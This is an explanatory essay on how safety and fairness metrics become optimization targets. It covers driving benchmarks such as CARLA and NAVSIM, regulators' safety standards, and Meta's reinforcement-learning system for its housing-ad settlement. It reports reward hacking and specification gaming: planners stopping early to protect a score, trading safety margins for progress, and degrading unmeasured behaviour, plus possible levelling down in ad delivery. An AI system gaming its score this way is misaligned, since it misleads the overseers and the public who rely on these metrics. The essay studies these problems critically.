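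Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The Act doesn't put a number on that level, which would be difficult because there are no separate crash statistics for careful and competent drivers. Waymo uses a similar benchmark in simulation, an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't calculate a real-world crash rate for such drivers either.

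The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules took another approach in Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping. The regulation bans collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its guidance describes a model driver for situations such as another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, then 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the model driver could have avoided the crash, the software should avoid it too. These numbers describe one driver in one situation and don't set an acceptable crash rate. The forum's later work on automated driving in general relies on audits, monitoring and a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

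The European Union comes closest to setting a rate. A footnote in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may use other measures. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 750 million miles without a death to demonstrate this rate, so before launch it would have to rely on simulation and other indirect evidence.

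The United States has no federal standard for how well automated cars must drive. NHTSA plans to write one based on "behavioral competencies", such as handling a particular traffic situation, and to test each competency. According to the rulemaking entry published by the Office of Management and Budget, the tests should be objective, practicable and repeatable, and there should be metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. The entry includes no crash rate, and the only step it lists is a first request for comments, scheduled for October 2026. The national strategy that the Department of Transportation released in September 2026 creates no binding obligations either, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes.

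NHTSA prefers tests because US law has manufacturers certify their own vehicles before selling them. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. A repeatable test can provide that certainty, but a crash rate can't, because it describes a whole fleet and takes millions of miles to measure. However, a company can also run a repeatable test thousands of times in simulation and train its software to pass.

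## What happens when driving systems are trained on their own score

The benchmarks in this section are driving tests that engineers can run thousands of times in simulation. They are not legal metrics, and no permit depends on them, but their scoring code is public, and so is much of the software trained to score well on them. Outsiders can therefore compare a system's driving before and after optimization, which they can't do with a self-driving company's private software.

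### Stopping early to protect a score

CARLA is a free simulator that many research groups use to test driving software. Its public competition, Leaderboard 2.0, ranked systems by a driving score, the percentage of the route a car completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor started at 1 and shrank with each infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplied it by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

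Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 12.4 km route, the average length of the official validation routes. Its score after d kilometres is

score = 100 × (d/12.4) × 0.6^d

Driving a second kilometre doubles the distance and multiplies the penalty factor by 0.6, so the score rises by a fifth. A third kilometre multiplies the distance by 1.5 and the penalty factor by 0.6 again, so the score falls by a tenth. The score peaks at about 6 percent after 1/ln(1/0.6) km, or just under 2 km. If the car finishes the route, it scores about 0.2 percent.

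The best stopping point is the same on any route longer than 2 km, so the incentive to stop early depends on route length. On a 12.4 km route, finishing scores higher than stopping early only if the car hits fewer than one vehicle every 6.3 km. On the 150-metre routes of Bench2Drive, another benchmark that uses CARLA, finishing scores higher unless the car hits more than 13 vehicles per kilometre.

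In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) calculated how far their own competition entry should drive before stopping to get the best score. They estimated that each kilometre multiplied its penalty factor by 0.43, which put the best stopping point at 1.18 km. Because this was only an estimate, they programmed the car to stop after 1.5 km. On the validation routes, the share of the route completed fell from 68.5 to 11.5 percent, while the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. Scores for identical software could differ by more than a point between leaderboard submissions, but that is too little to explain the rise. The entry came second in the competition's sensor track.

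The researchers added the stop by hand to software that had learned to drive by imitating a rule-based driver. If they had used the driving score as a reinforcement learning reward, stopping would have raised that reward, and the software might have found the stopping point by trial and error.

Zimmerlin and colleagues also concluded that their rivals' good submissions all stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly", because none had completed more than 18.1 percent of its routes. That evidence is weak, because a car that crashes and gets stuck also completes little of its route. UniAD, an older system, completed 1.4 percent of the validation routes without any stopping rule.

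Their remedy is a *normalized driving score*, which multiplies route completion by the average penalty per kilometre instead of the total penalty. The car in the example would then score about 9 by stopping at its old optimum and 60 by finishing. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, give the competition entry a normalized score of 4.94 when it keeps driving. With early stopping, its completion and penalty figures imply a score of roughly 2. (Both figures use harsher penalties than the original score.)

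The competition's organizers chose a different formula for Leaderboard 2.1. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) gives the new penalty factor as 1/(1 + S), where S increases by 1.0 for each pedestrian hit, 0.7 for each vehicle and 0.6 for each static object. With one vehicle collision per kilometre, the car would score about 7 after 2 km and 10 at the end, so it should keep going.

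The new formula only removes the incentive to stop if infractions are spread fairly evenly along the route. Suppose a car has driven half the route without an infraction and would hit two vehicles in the second half. It would score 50 by stopping there and 42 by finishing. A system that could recognize a difficult stretch ahead would still gain by stopping before it.

A higher score under the new formula can also come with little improvement in safety. Koran and colleagues added a collision-warning module to the software Zimmerlin and colleagues had used. The software's driving score rose by 14 percent, but its collisions per kilometre fell by only 2 percent, from 1.65 to 1.61.

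### The PDM score as a reward

NAVSIM is a benchmark built from about 120 hours of recorded city driving. The software receives camera images and other sensor data from one moment in a recording and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. As *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, a simulator then drives a simplified car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score:

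PDM = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 for other collisions that are its fault.
- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress) measures how far the car gets along its route, compared with a rule-based reference planner.
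- TTC scores time-to-collision.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

A collision or a road departure can reduce a scene's score to zero, while an uncomfortable plan loses only a sixth. The benchmark multiplies the parts of the score within each scene, then averages the results over 12,146 scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that multiplying the averages of the parts therefore doesn't give the average score.

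Training on such a score is straightforward because a computer can calculate it for any plan. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates a group of plans for the same scene, runs each in the NAVSIM simulator, and rewards safety, staying on the road, progress and comfort. It subtracts the group's average reward from each plan's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely. The planners ReCogDrive (2025) and NoRD (2026) use the PDM score itself as their reward. Qwen-Drive (2026) raises the weight on progress from 5 to 6, lowers the weight on time-to-collision from 5 to 4, keeps the weight on comfort at 2, and adds a reward for staying close to the human driver's path.

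Lian and colleagues want to go beyond imitation because human drivers make mistakes. In one NAVSIM recording from Singapore, the driver is on the wrong side of the road, and in one from Las Vegas, the driver turns left against a traffic light. Software that only imitates people can learn these mistakes.

By September 2026 a planner had scored higher than the human drivers. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, gives the company's DriveRL system a PDM score of 95.8, against 94.8 for the humans. DriveRL trained on its own reward instead of the PDM score. That reward combines penalties for serious events, a bonus for reaching a goal and the product of six measures of driving quality. DriveRL trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once for about 21 hours, or up to 330 years of driving. It also received the exact positions of everything around it instead of camera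 images. Xiaomi's camera-based version, DriveZero, generates 64 plans, predicts the PDM score of each and chooses the plan with the highest. It scored 94.8, or 95.3 with extra simulated training data.

The parts of the score show how planners overtook the human drivers. The table adds a planner from October 2026, described in *TerraTransfer++* (2026).

| Part of the score | Human drivers | DriveRL | TerraTransfer++ |
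|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| Stays on drivable surface | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Time-to-collision | 100 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 91.5 | 96.9 |
| PDM score | 94.8 | 95.8 | 95.5 |

The human drivers lose points almost entirely on progress, so a planner can outscore them only by covering more ground. TerraTransfer++ gains 9.4 points on progress and loses 7.8 on time-to-collision. Because the two have equal weight, this trade raises the overall score, though a passenger might consider the driving worse.

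More progress can mean better driving. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitated although the road ahead was clear. But a driver may also wait for a reason that doesn't show up within four seconds. The comparison favours the human in one respect, because the recorded traffic had adjusted to the human's path and can't adjust to the planner's.

Other planners have since matched or passed the human score. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports 95.5 for its best version. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) calls this part of NAVSIM largely saturated and notes that it doesn't test whether a planner can recover after drifting off the human's path.

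The score also doesn't measure whether the car follows its assigned route. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fork where the car should bear right, but a plan that safely continues straight can still score highly. The paper proposes adding one check for following the route and another for obeying red lights and solid lane markings. A language model performs the second check from camera images and could make mistakes.

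### What got worse as scores rose

*When the Score Becomes the Target*, a September 2026 study by researchers at the University of North Texas and Toyota, is the most thorough test of what optimization does to these planners. It compares seven planners before and after optimization, using software the original teams released. In five of them, the first version imitates human driving and the second has had reinforcement learning. The sixth, GTRS-Dense, switches from expert supervision to learning from reward scores. The seventh, TOAD, leaves its trained software unchanged and searches for a plan with a higher predicted PDM score each time it drives.

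The table includes measures of behaviour that the PDM score ignores or barely registers, with values before and after optimization. *Driving direction* measures whether the car avoids travelling against oncoming traffic, and *lane keeping* measures whether it stays near the centre of its lane. *Heading jitter* adds up how abruptly the planned path changes its rate of turning, so a wobbly path has a high value. *Adherence error* is the largest distance between the planned path and the path the simulated car followed. Higher is better in the first three columns, and lower is better in the last two.

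| Planner | PDM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) | Adherence error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 |
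| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| GTRS-Dense | 89.3 → 90.3 | 98.5 → 98.1 | 87.5 → 86.6 | 0.48 → 0.50 | 1.16 → 1.11 |
| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.9 → 96.5 | 84.9 → 84.0 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 0.71 → 0.72 |

Lane keeping got worse in every pair except NoRD's. Jitter roughly tripled in DiffusionDrive and the small ReCogDrive, but it fell in NoRD and TOAD. Some of the smallest changes could be due to chance, including Qwen-Drive's on driving direction and TOAD's on the PDM score. Losses on driving direction were small, at 1.3 points or less, and most planners also improved on things the score does count, such as staying on the road.

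The study traces these results to three weaknesses in the score. The simplest is that driving direction has a weight of zero. The researchers built 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical in everything the score counts, but one plan in each pair drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic. The average scores differed by 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If driving direction had been a multiplier like NC, the wrong-way plans would have lost about 0.8.

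Thresholds hide other differences between plans. Plans failed the comfort check in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, so comfort hardly ever affected the score. On 274 of 450 difficult scenes, the optimized version of DiffusionDrive produced several plans that tied for the top score but ranged from smooth to very wobbly.

The simulator also makes jerky plans look smoother than they are. Before it scores a plan, a standard controller steers the simulated car along the path and smooths out much of the wobble. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in the small ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Smoothing DiffusionDrive's plans by hand removed at least 70 percent of the jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01. Training on the score therefore barely rewarded smooth planning.

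NoRD improved on nearly every measure, for two possible reasons, neither of which the study tested. It started from a much lower score, so it had more obvious mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may keep it from planning strange ones. NoRD's progress score rose by 9 points even though its plans became slightly slower and shorter. A plan that crashes or leaves the road gets no credit for progress, and NoRD made fewer such plans.

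TOAD's search penalizes discomfort and straying from the original plan, and its results give some evidence that this restraint helps. After ten rounds of search on difficult scenes, the plans TOAD used scored 0.931 on driving direction, compared with 0.906 for the plans with the highest predicted PDM scores.

### A broader score

The extended PDM score in NAVSIM's second version covers some of the omissions. It adds driving direction and traffic lights as multipliers, and puts lane keeping and two stricter comfort tests into the weighted average. When TOAD searched for plans that did well on this score, driving direction improved slightly instead of getting worse.

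The extended score also shows how much the earlier gains depended on the original formula. *When the Score Becomes the Target* tested four of the planners on the full version of the extended benchmark, which includes scenes where the car starts away from the human's path. After reinforcement learning, both ReCogDrive versions and Qwen-Drive still stayed on the road more often. But on the original scenes, their scores for *extended comfort*, which measures whether successive plans specify similar motion, fell from 76–81 to 20–34. Their overall scores did not clearly change, while the overall score of the fourth planner, NoRD, rose from 17.8 to 25.7.

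DriveRL has the same weakness. On the original scenes it scored 18 for extended comfort, compared with 79 for a much weaker planner that imitates people. A passenger might well notice that difference, but extended comfort isn't part of the score on which DriveRL beat the human drivers.

Optimization can also correct behaviour that the extended score covers. Lian and colleagues used their method to improve human paths that had done badly on that score. Compliance with traffic lights rose from 70 to 78 and lane keeping from 46 to 67, but extended comfort fell from 57 to 49.

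### Whether the gains survive when the car keeps driving

A wobbly plan may not matter if the controller always smooths it out, but NAVSIM can't be used to check this because each test ends after one plan. *When the Score Becomes the Target* therefore ran five planners on 288 difficult scenes in a simulator where the car makes a new plan every half second, based on where the last one took it. Each scene ran twice, once with the standard controller following the plan and once in playback, where the simulator placed the car exactly at the planned positions.

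| Planner | Change in PDM score with the controller | Change in PDM score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +21.8 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive, large | +15.8 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | +13.6 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | +18.6 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | +7.3 | +9.3 |

Optimization helped every planner when the controller was present, but without the controller, three of the five did much worse than before. After reinforcement learning, Qwen-Drive left the road in 27 scenes with the controller, down from 66, but in 111 scenes in playback, which omits the controller, up from 26. In an earlier set of playback runs, most of Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down, but each new plan tended to set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment. In one scene, the car accelerated from about 5 to 17 m/s and left the road.

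These results show that the gains could depend on the simulator's controller, which the engineers weren't training. Such gains may disappear in a real car, which has its own controller, brakes and tyres. Playback is less realistic than the controller, because no real car follows a plan exactly, so the results don't show that the optimized planners would crash on the road.

The runs with the controller used traffic that only replayed its recorded movements. The best evidence from traffic that reacts comes from Plan-R1, a planner whose training reward closely resembles the score used by nuPlan, a benchmark with 15-second drives. Reinforcement learning raised Plan-R1's score in reactive traffic from 81.0 to 87.7. The planner left the road less often, made more progress and planned smoother paths, but its average peak forward and backward jerk rose by about a quarter. There was no clear change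 in at-fault collisions, so the higher score is not good evidence that it crashes less.

DriveRL also does well on nuPlan, scoring 95.2 when other traffic replays its recorded movements, compared with 93.5 for the recorded human drivers. The gap is much larger when other traffic reacts to the car, 94.3 against 80.3, but that comparison is unfair to the humans because their recorded path can't respond when other cars behave differently.

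Results are less impressive on HUGSIM, which rebuilds real streets as a simulation the car can drive through. DriveZero's best version scored 46.6 without training on that benchmark, well above the previous best of 38.5. But it completed only 54.5 percent of its routes, even though its PDM score is higher than the human drivers'. DrivoR-Scale, an earlier planner, has a PDM score 11 points higher than UniAD's, yet it completes almost the same share of its HUGSIM routes, 46.4 percent compared with UniAD's 45.9 percent. *Driving on Memory* (2026), an audit of the popular benchmarks NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, found that they differ markedly in how much interaction with other road users they require.

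### How far this applies to mandated metrics

Omission is the problem most likely to carry over to mandated metrics, because it comes from the formula rather than from the simulation. A crash rate, for example, doesn't count blocked ambulances. The benchmark results suggest that behaviour left out of the score often gets worse, though usually only slightly and not in every system. An agency would struggle to notice a loss of one or two points in behaviour it doesn't measure.

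The simulated controller matters less for counts from public roads. California's braking reports record what the car did on the road, so an improvement that existed only in a company's simulator would not change the count. The risk is greater when a regulator accepts simulation as evidence, as it may have to when serious crashes are too rare to count.

Unlike the earlier example of a car that brakes just below California's reportable rate, *When the Score Becomes the Target* did not find planners driving just inside the comfort limits. For DiffusionDrive on difficult scenes, the largest value in each scene averaged only about a third of its limit. But this is a weak test, because a planner rarely has to accelerate or brake close to the limits to make good progress in four seconds. A braking penalty would give planners more reason to brake just below the threshold, since reportable stops are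 often necessary.

The closest legal equivalent to these benchmarks would be the repeatable tests that NHTSA wants to write. Gerstenecker and colleagues show what can go wrong when software is overfitted to such tests. They trained a planner by imitation on data from a simulator whose obstacles varied little. It learned to swerve around roadworks, but it still swerved when the researchers moved them to the opposite lane. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign standing in the road, it didn't react. Its normalized driving score was 28.6 when its training data included the test town and 13.4 when it didn't. An agency that published a fixed set of test scenes could see a similar gap between test results and driving elsewhere, even if no company trained on the pass mark itself.

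These results don't show how often companies would game a mandated metric. Seven pairs of research planners are a small, non-random sample. Researchers also compete on a single number and carry no passengers, whereas a company has to worry about lawsuits, customers and crashes that its metric doesn't count. Those pressures should discourage the crudest tricks, such as parking after 1.5 km, but they would do less to prevent small losses in lane keeping or smoothness, which a company might also miss unless it measured them separately.

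## A legal settlement's metric as a reward: Meta's housing ads

Meta's work on housing ads came closer to training on a mandated metric than any of the driving examples did. In 2022, Meta settled a discrimination case by agreeing to keep a fairness metric within limits. Its engineers trained a reinforcement learning system on a reward derived from that metric, and outside researchers later tested how the system affected ads.

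### The settlement

A landlord advertising on Facebook chooses an audience, such as adults in one city, and Meta's software decides which of them see the ad. The software favours people it predicts will respond, so an ad aimed at everyone can still go mostly to one group. In 2018, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint about Meta's housing ads. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022, alleging that Meta's targeting options and delivery software violated the Fair Housing Act, and a judge approved a settlement six days later. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, according to the Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

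The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, so the required software changes mattered far more. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to build a *Variance Reduction System* that would make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely match the eligible audience by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta and the government had until mid-December 2022 to agree on the system's targets. If they had failed, the whole agreement would have lapsed at the end of the year.

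During those months Meta had to report on its prototype's performance as it prepared to propose targets. The two sides agreed on the targets in January 2023. Some are as exact as 91.7 percent, which suggests that they reflect what the system could achieve at least as much as any view of acceptable disparity. A government that negotiates this way gets a target the company can meet, but it may not find out whether a stricter one was feasible.

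### The metric and its targets

An ad's *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The metric weights each person by the number of ads they saw. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but each woman saw 300 ads and each man saw 200, the women's eligible share is 60 percent.

The weighting is defensible, since people who scroll more give Meta more chances to show them any particular ad. But it also gives a lower baseline to a group that Meta shows fewer ads. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), written for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that a fairness goal shouldn't depend on how a platform delivered ads in the past.

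If e is a group's eligible share and d is its share of the ad's impressions (the times Meta displayed the ad), the metric is

V = ½ Σ |d − e|

where the sum runs over all the groups. Meta and the government call V the ad's *variance*, although it has nothing to do with variance in statistics. The table works through an invented ad.

| Group | Eligible share | Share of impressions | Gap in points |
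|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 32% | +12 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | −2 |
| White | 50% | 42% | −8 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | −2 |

The absolute values of the gaps add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, 12 percent. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, Meta would have had to show 120 of them to people in other groups to match the eligible audience.

The targets apply to Meta's housing ads as a whole. *Coverage* is the percentage of ads whose variance is within a limit, and Meta must reach a minimum coverage in each four-month period. The table gives the targets and the results for May to August 2024, from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance.

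| Limit on variance | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Reported | Target, ads with 1,000+ impressions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target by 3 to 8 points. The invented ad above would miss the 10 percent limit for race, but Meta could still comply, because up to 19 percent of ads with at least 1,000 impressions may miss it. If Meta fell short in one period, it would have to explain why and fix the problem. The parties could start a formal dispute, which could end in court, only after two failures in a row.

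### How the controller changes bids

Every time someone reaches a place where an ad can appear, Meta runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta's engineers intervene in that auction. An ad's total bid becomes

total bid = advertiser bid × multiplier + quality bid

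The advertiser bid is what an impression is worth to the advertiser, and the quality bid reflects the user's experience of the ad. The multiplier is normally 1. For a housing ad, the system sets it as follows:

1. It looks up the ad's latest gaps by sex and estimated race, and keeps only their signs. It therefore records that Black users are above their eligible share, but not by how much.
2. It retrieves a *user embedding*, a list of numbers that summarizes the person's activity. Another network, trained on clicks, produces these embeddings without using sex, race or anything derived directly from them.
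3. Two controllers, one for sex and one for race, each vote on whether to raise the bid. The system raises it only if both vote to do so.
4. A raised bid gets a fixed multiplier, large enough to have won about 40 percent of past auctions. Otherwise, one version of the system leaves the bid alone. A second version cuts it by a fixed multiplier that would have put the ad last about 85 percent of the time.
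5. The auction proceeds as usual. After every *k* impressions, the system updates the ad's gaps, adding random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.

Suppose a housing ad has an advertiser bid of 4 and a quality bid of 2, and the best rival has a total of 7. The housing ad loses, 6 to 7. With a multiplier of 1.3 on the advertiser bid, its total rises to 7.2 and it wins. The advertiser never sees the multiplier and usually doesn't see the bid, because Meta bids automatically from the advertiser's budget.

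Each controller learns from a reward, which it receives once per batch of *k* impressions:

R = −Σ sign(v) × n

Here v is a group's gap (d − e) before the batch, and n is the number of impressions the group received during the batch. The reward rises by 1 for each impression shown to a group below its eligible share and falls by 1 for each impression shown to a group above it. In the invented ad, if a batch of ten impressions had three shown to Black users and seven to everyone else, the reward would be 7 − 3 = 4.

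The controller receives only a total reward for each batch, so it has to estimate how much each impression contributed. A neural network predicts a value for each impression from the person's embedding and the signs of the gaps, and training adjusts the network until its predictions add up to the batch's reward. The training batches come from a simulator that changed bids at random. Meta's engineers also add a copy of each batch with the signs reversed, so that each group is below its share as often as above it in the training data.

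The network never receives anyone's sex or race. But it can do better than chance only if people's activity contains some information about these traits, so in effect it learns to predict who belongs to a group that has seen too little of the ad.

### The sign of a gap and its size

The reward is a proxy for the settlement's metric, which is itself a proxy for fair access to housing. The metric measures how large the gaps are, whereas the reward depends only on their direction.

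The difference can matter when there are more than two groups. Suppose the invented ad has had 1,000 impressions and gets 100 more before the system updates its gaps. The reward is +100 whether all 100 go to White users or all go to Hispanic users. If they go to White users, who are 8 points below their eligible share, the variance falls from 12 to 9.1 percent. If they go to Hispanic users, who are only 2 points below, that group overshoots its share and the variance rises to 14.5 percent.

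Frequent updates would largely prevent this. The Hispanic gap would close after about 25 impressions, and at the next update those impressions would start to count against the controller. Meta hasn't published *k*, so outsiders can't tell how much overshooting to expect. With only two groups, as in the sex metric, the gaps are always equal and opposite, so the sign of either one is enough to determine which way the controller should adjust.

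Using only the sign also has an advantage over rewarding coverage directly. A reward for each ad within the 10 percent limit wouldn't train the controller to improve an ad from 9 percent to 2, or to work on an ad that was too far outside the limit to bring within it. Meta's controller has no information about where the limits are, so it can't learn to leave ads just inside them. It also has very few ways to game its reward, because it can only choose between two actions in each auction and Meta trains it to value each impression separately.

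The engineers' own tests showed a clear improvement in the legal metric. In a two-week live trial, the version that could also lower bids cut the share of ads outside the 10 percent limit by 76 percent for sex and 54 percent for race. In simulation, the reductions were 92 and 68 percent. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the demands of running the system live and to a simulator that doesn't perfectly reproduce real auctions. The version that could only raise bids did worse in every comparison, with live reductions of 54 percent for sex and 30 percent for race.

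### An outside test with paired ads

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the first independent test of the system on real ads. They bought each ad twice with the same settings, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, they used ads for golf, insurance, a financial product, two universities and a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women.

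The researchers tested each of the six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, for a total of 36 pairs. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received at least 1,100 impressions. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it reports their region, so for the race tests the researchers took all their Black voters from some media markets and all their White voters from others.

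Race variance was above 10 percent in all 18 race tests without the system and below 10 percent in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5 percent. Sex variance needed less correction because it was already below 5 percent for 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads.

The evidence on race is good, although Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible shares because they couldn't see the ones Meta used. They averaged the results of the labelled ads, which almost guarantees that those ads look close to the baseline. But they also checked how many of the voters on their lists Meta had matched to real accounts. Black voters made up 43 percent of the matches, and 42 percent of the impressions of labelled ads went to Black users, so the estimate is probably about right.

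Alongside the improvement, the labelled ads reached on average 9.82 percent fewer people than the unlabelled ones and cost 12.02 percent more per person reached. These are largely the same finding, because reaching 10 percent fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11 percent. The two ads in each pair ran on different audiences to keep them from competing with each other, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the variation between them. The test also can't separate the effect of the bid changes from anything else Meta does differently for ads labelled as housing.

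One would expect this reward to reduce reach. Every batch contains the same number of impressions, so the controller earns the same reward whether an ad takes an hour or a day to collect them, and whether they cost $5 or $10. The reward also does not depend on how many different people see the ad. In the earlier driving research, behaviour that a score did not measure often got worse once a system trained on that score, and reach may be another example.

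### Employment and credit ads

When the case settled, ProPublica reported that Meta had volunteered to extend the system to employment and credit ads. No binding target applied to those ads. To test how well the extension worked, Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad on three audiences under each label.

| Label | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
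| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment and credit versions still differed from the estimated eligible share of 42 percent by at least 13 percentage points, more than the limit for housing ads allows. The housing label almost eliminated the disparity.

The comparison suggests that the binding target mattered, since the company, the ad and the stated method were the same. The obvious explanation is that Meta tuned the system to meet a target where it had one and was more lenient elsewhere. One ad tested on three audiences can't prove that, and Meta may have had technical reasons for the difference, such as less data on how these ads compete. The result is also a reason not to dismiss the metric as useless because of its flaws.

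### What the terms allow and what Meta did

Imana and colleagues identify three ways Meta could satisfy the settlement without giving more people access to housing ads. There is much stronger evidence that Meta has used one of them than that it has used the other two.

The metric counts impressions instead of people. If men and women have equal eligible shares, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. No one has shown that Meta meets its targets by repeating ads to the same people. The fall in reach doesn't prove this, because total impressions may have fallen too. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached in each group, which would close this gap. An agency might still want to monitor impressions, since a system could then show an ad many times to each person in one group and only once to each person in another.

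Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, however many people see it, so Meta could comply without changing how it delivers its largest advertisers' ads. The race target allows 19 percent of ads to exceed the 10 percent limit. In the sample the researchers used, of nearly 33,000 political ads that Meta showed in 2024, the 19 percent with the most impressions accounted for 78.9 percent of the 1.3 billion total.

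Housing ads may be less concentrated than political ads, and there is no evidence that Meta exempts large advertisers. The compliance figures are weak evidence that it doesn't, since coverage was higher among ads with at least 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, so these figures tell us almost nothing about the largest campaigns. Guidehouse could easily check whether coverage is lower for large campaigns, because Meta gives it the impression count and variance of every ad it reviews. Imana and colleagues want the reviewer to make that comparison, and want separate coverage targets for small and large campaigns.

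The third way is to reduce access for the group that sees an ad most, which researchers call *levelling down*. Suppose an ad has 600 impressions to women and 400 to men, and the eligible audience is half women and half men. The variance is 10 percent. Meta could bring it to zero either by showing the ad 200 more times to men or by showing it 200 fewer times to women.

In four of the evaluation's six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other didn't gain a matching amount. These results show that this can happen in practice, but six comparisons of one ad can't show how common it is across Meta's platforms or that anyone at Meta intended it. A rule against reducing an ad's total reach could prevent this, though Meta would then have to absorb more of the cost or find a cheaper method.

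The metric also leaves out some forms of discrimination. The government's complaint covered race, sex, religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets cover only race and sex. Ebadolahi notes that the targets also don't measure combinations of the two. Suppose an audience consists of equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. If Meta showed an ad only to Black women and White men, in equal numbers, the variance would be zero for both race and sex, even though no Black men or White women saw the ad.

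### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tested a much simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and compared the results with one $20 campaign that had Meta's system switched on. They repeated the comparison 36 times with the same six ads. In the great majority of cases, the split budget reached more people in every group, so it cost less per person.

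This is good evidence that fairer delivery doesn't have to reduce reach, but weaker evidence that Meta should switch to the simpler method. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach, so a split campaign could still miss the settlement's targets. Splitting by two sexes and four racial groups would also require eight campaigns, which is awkward for a landlord spending $20.

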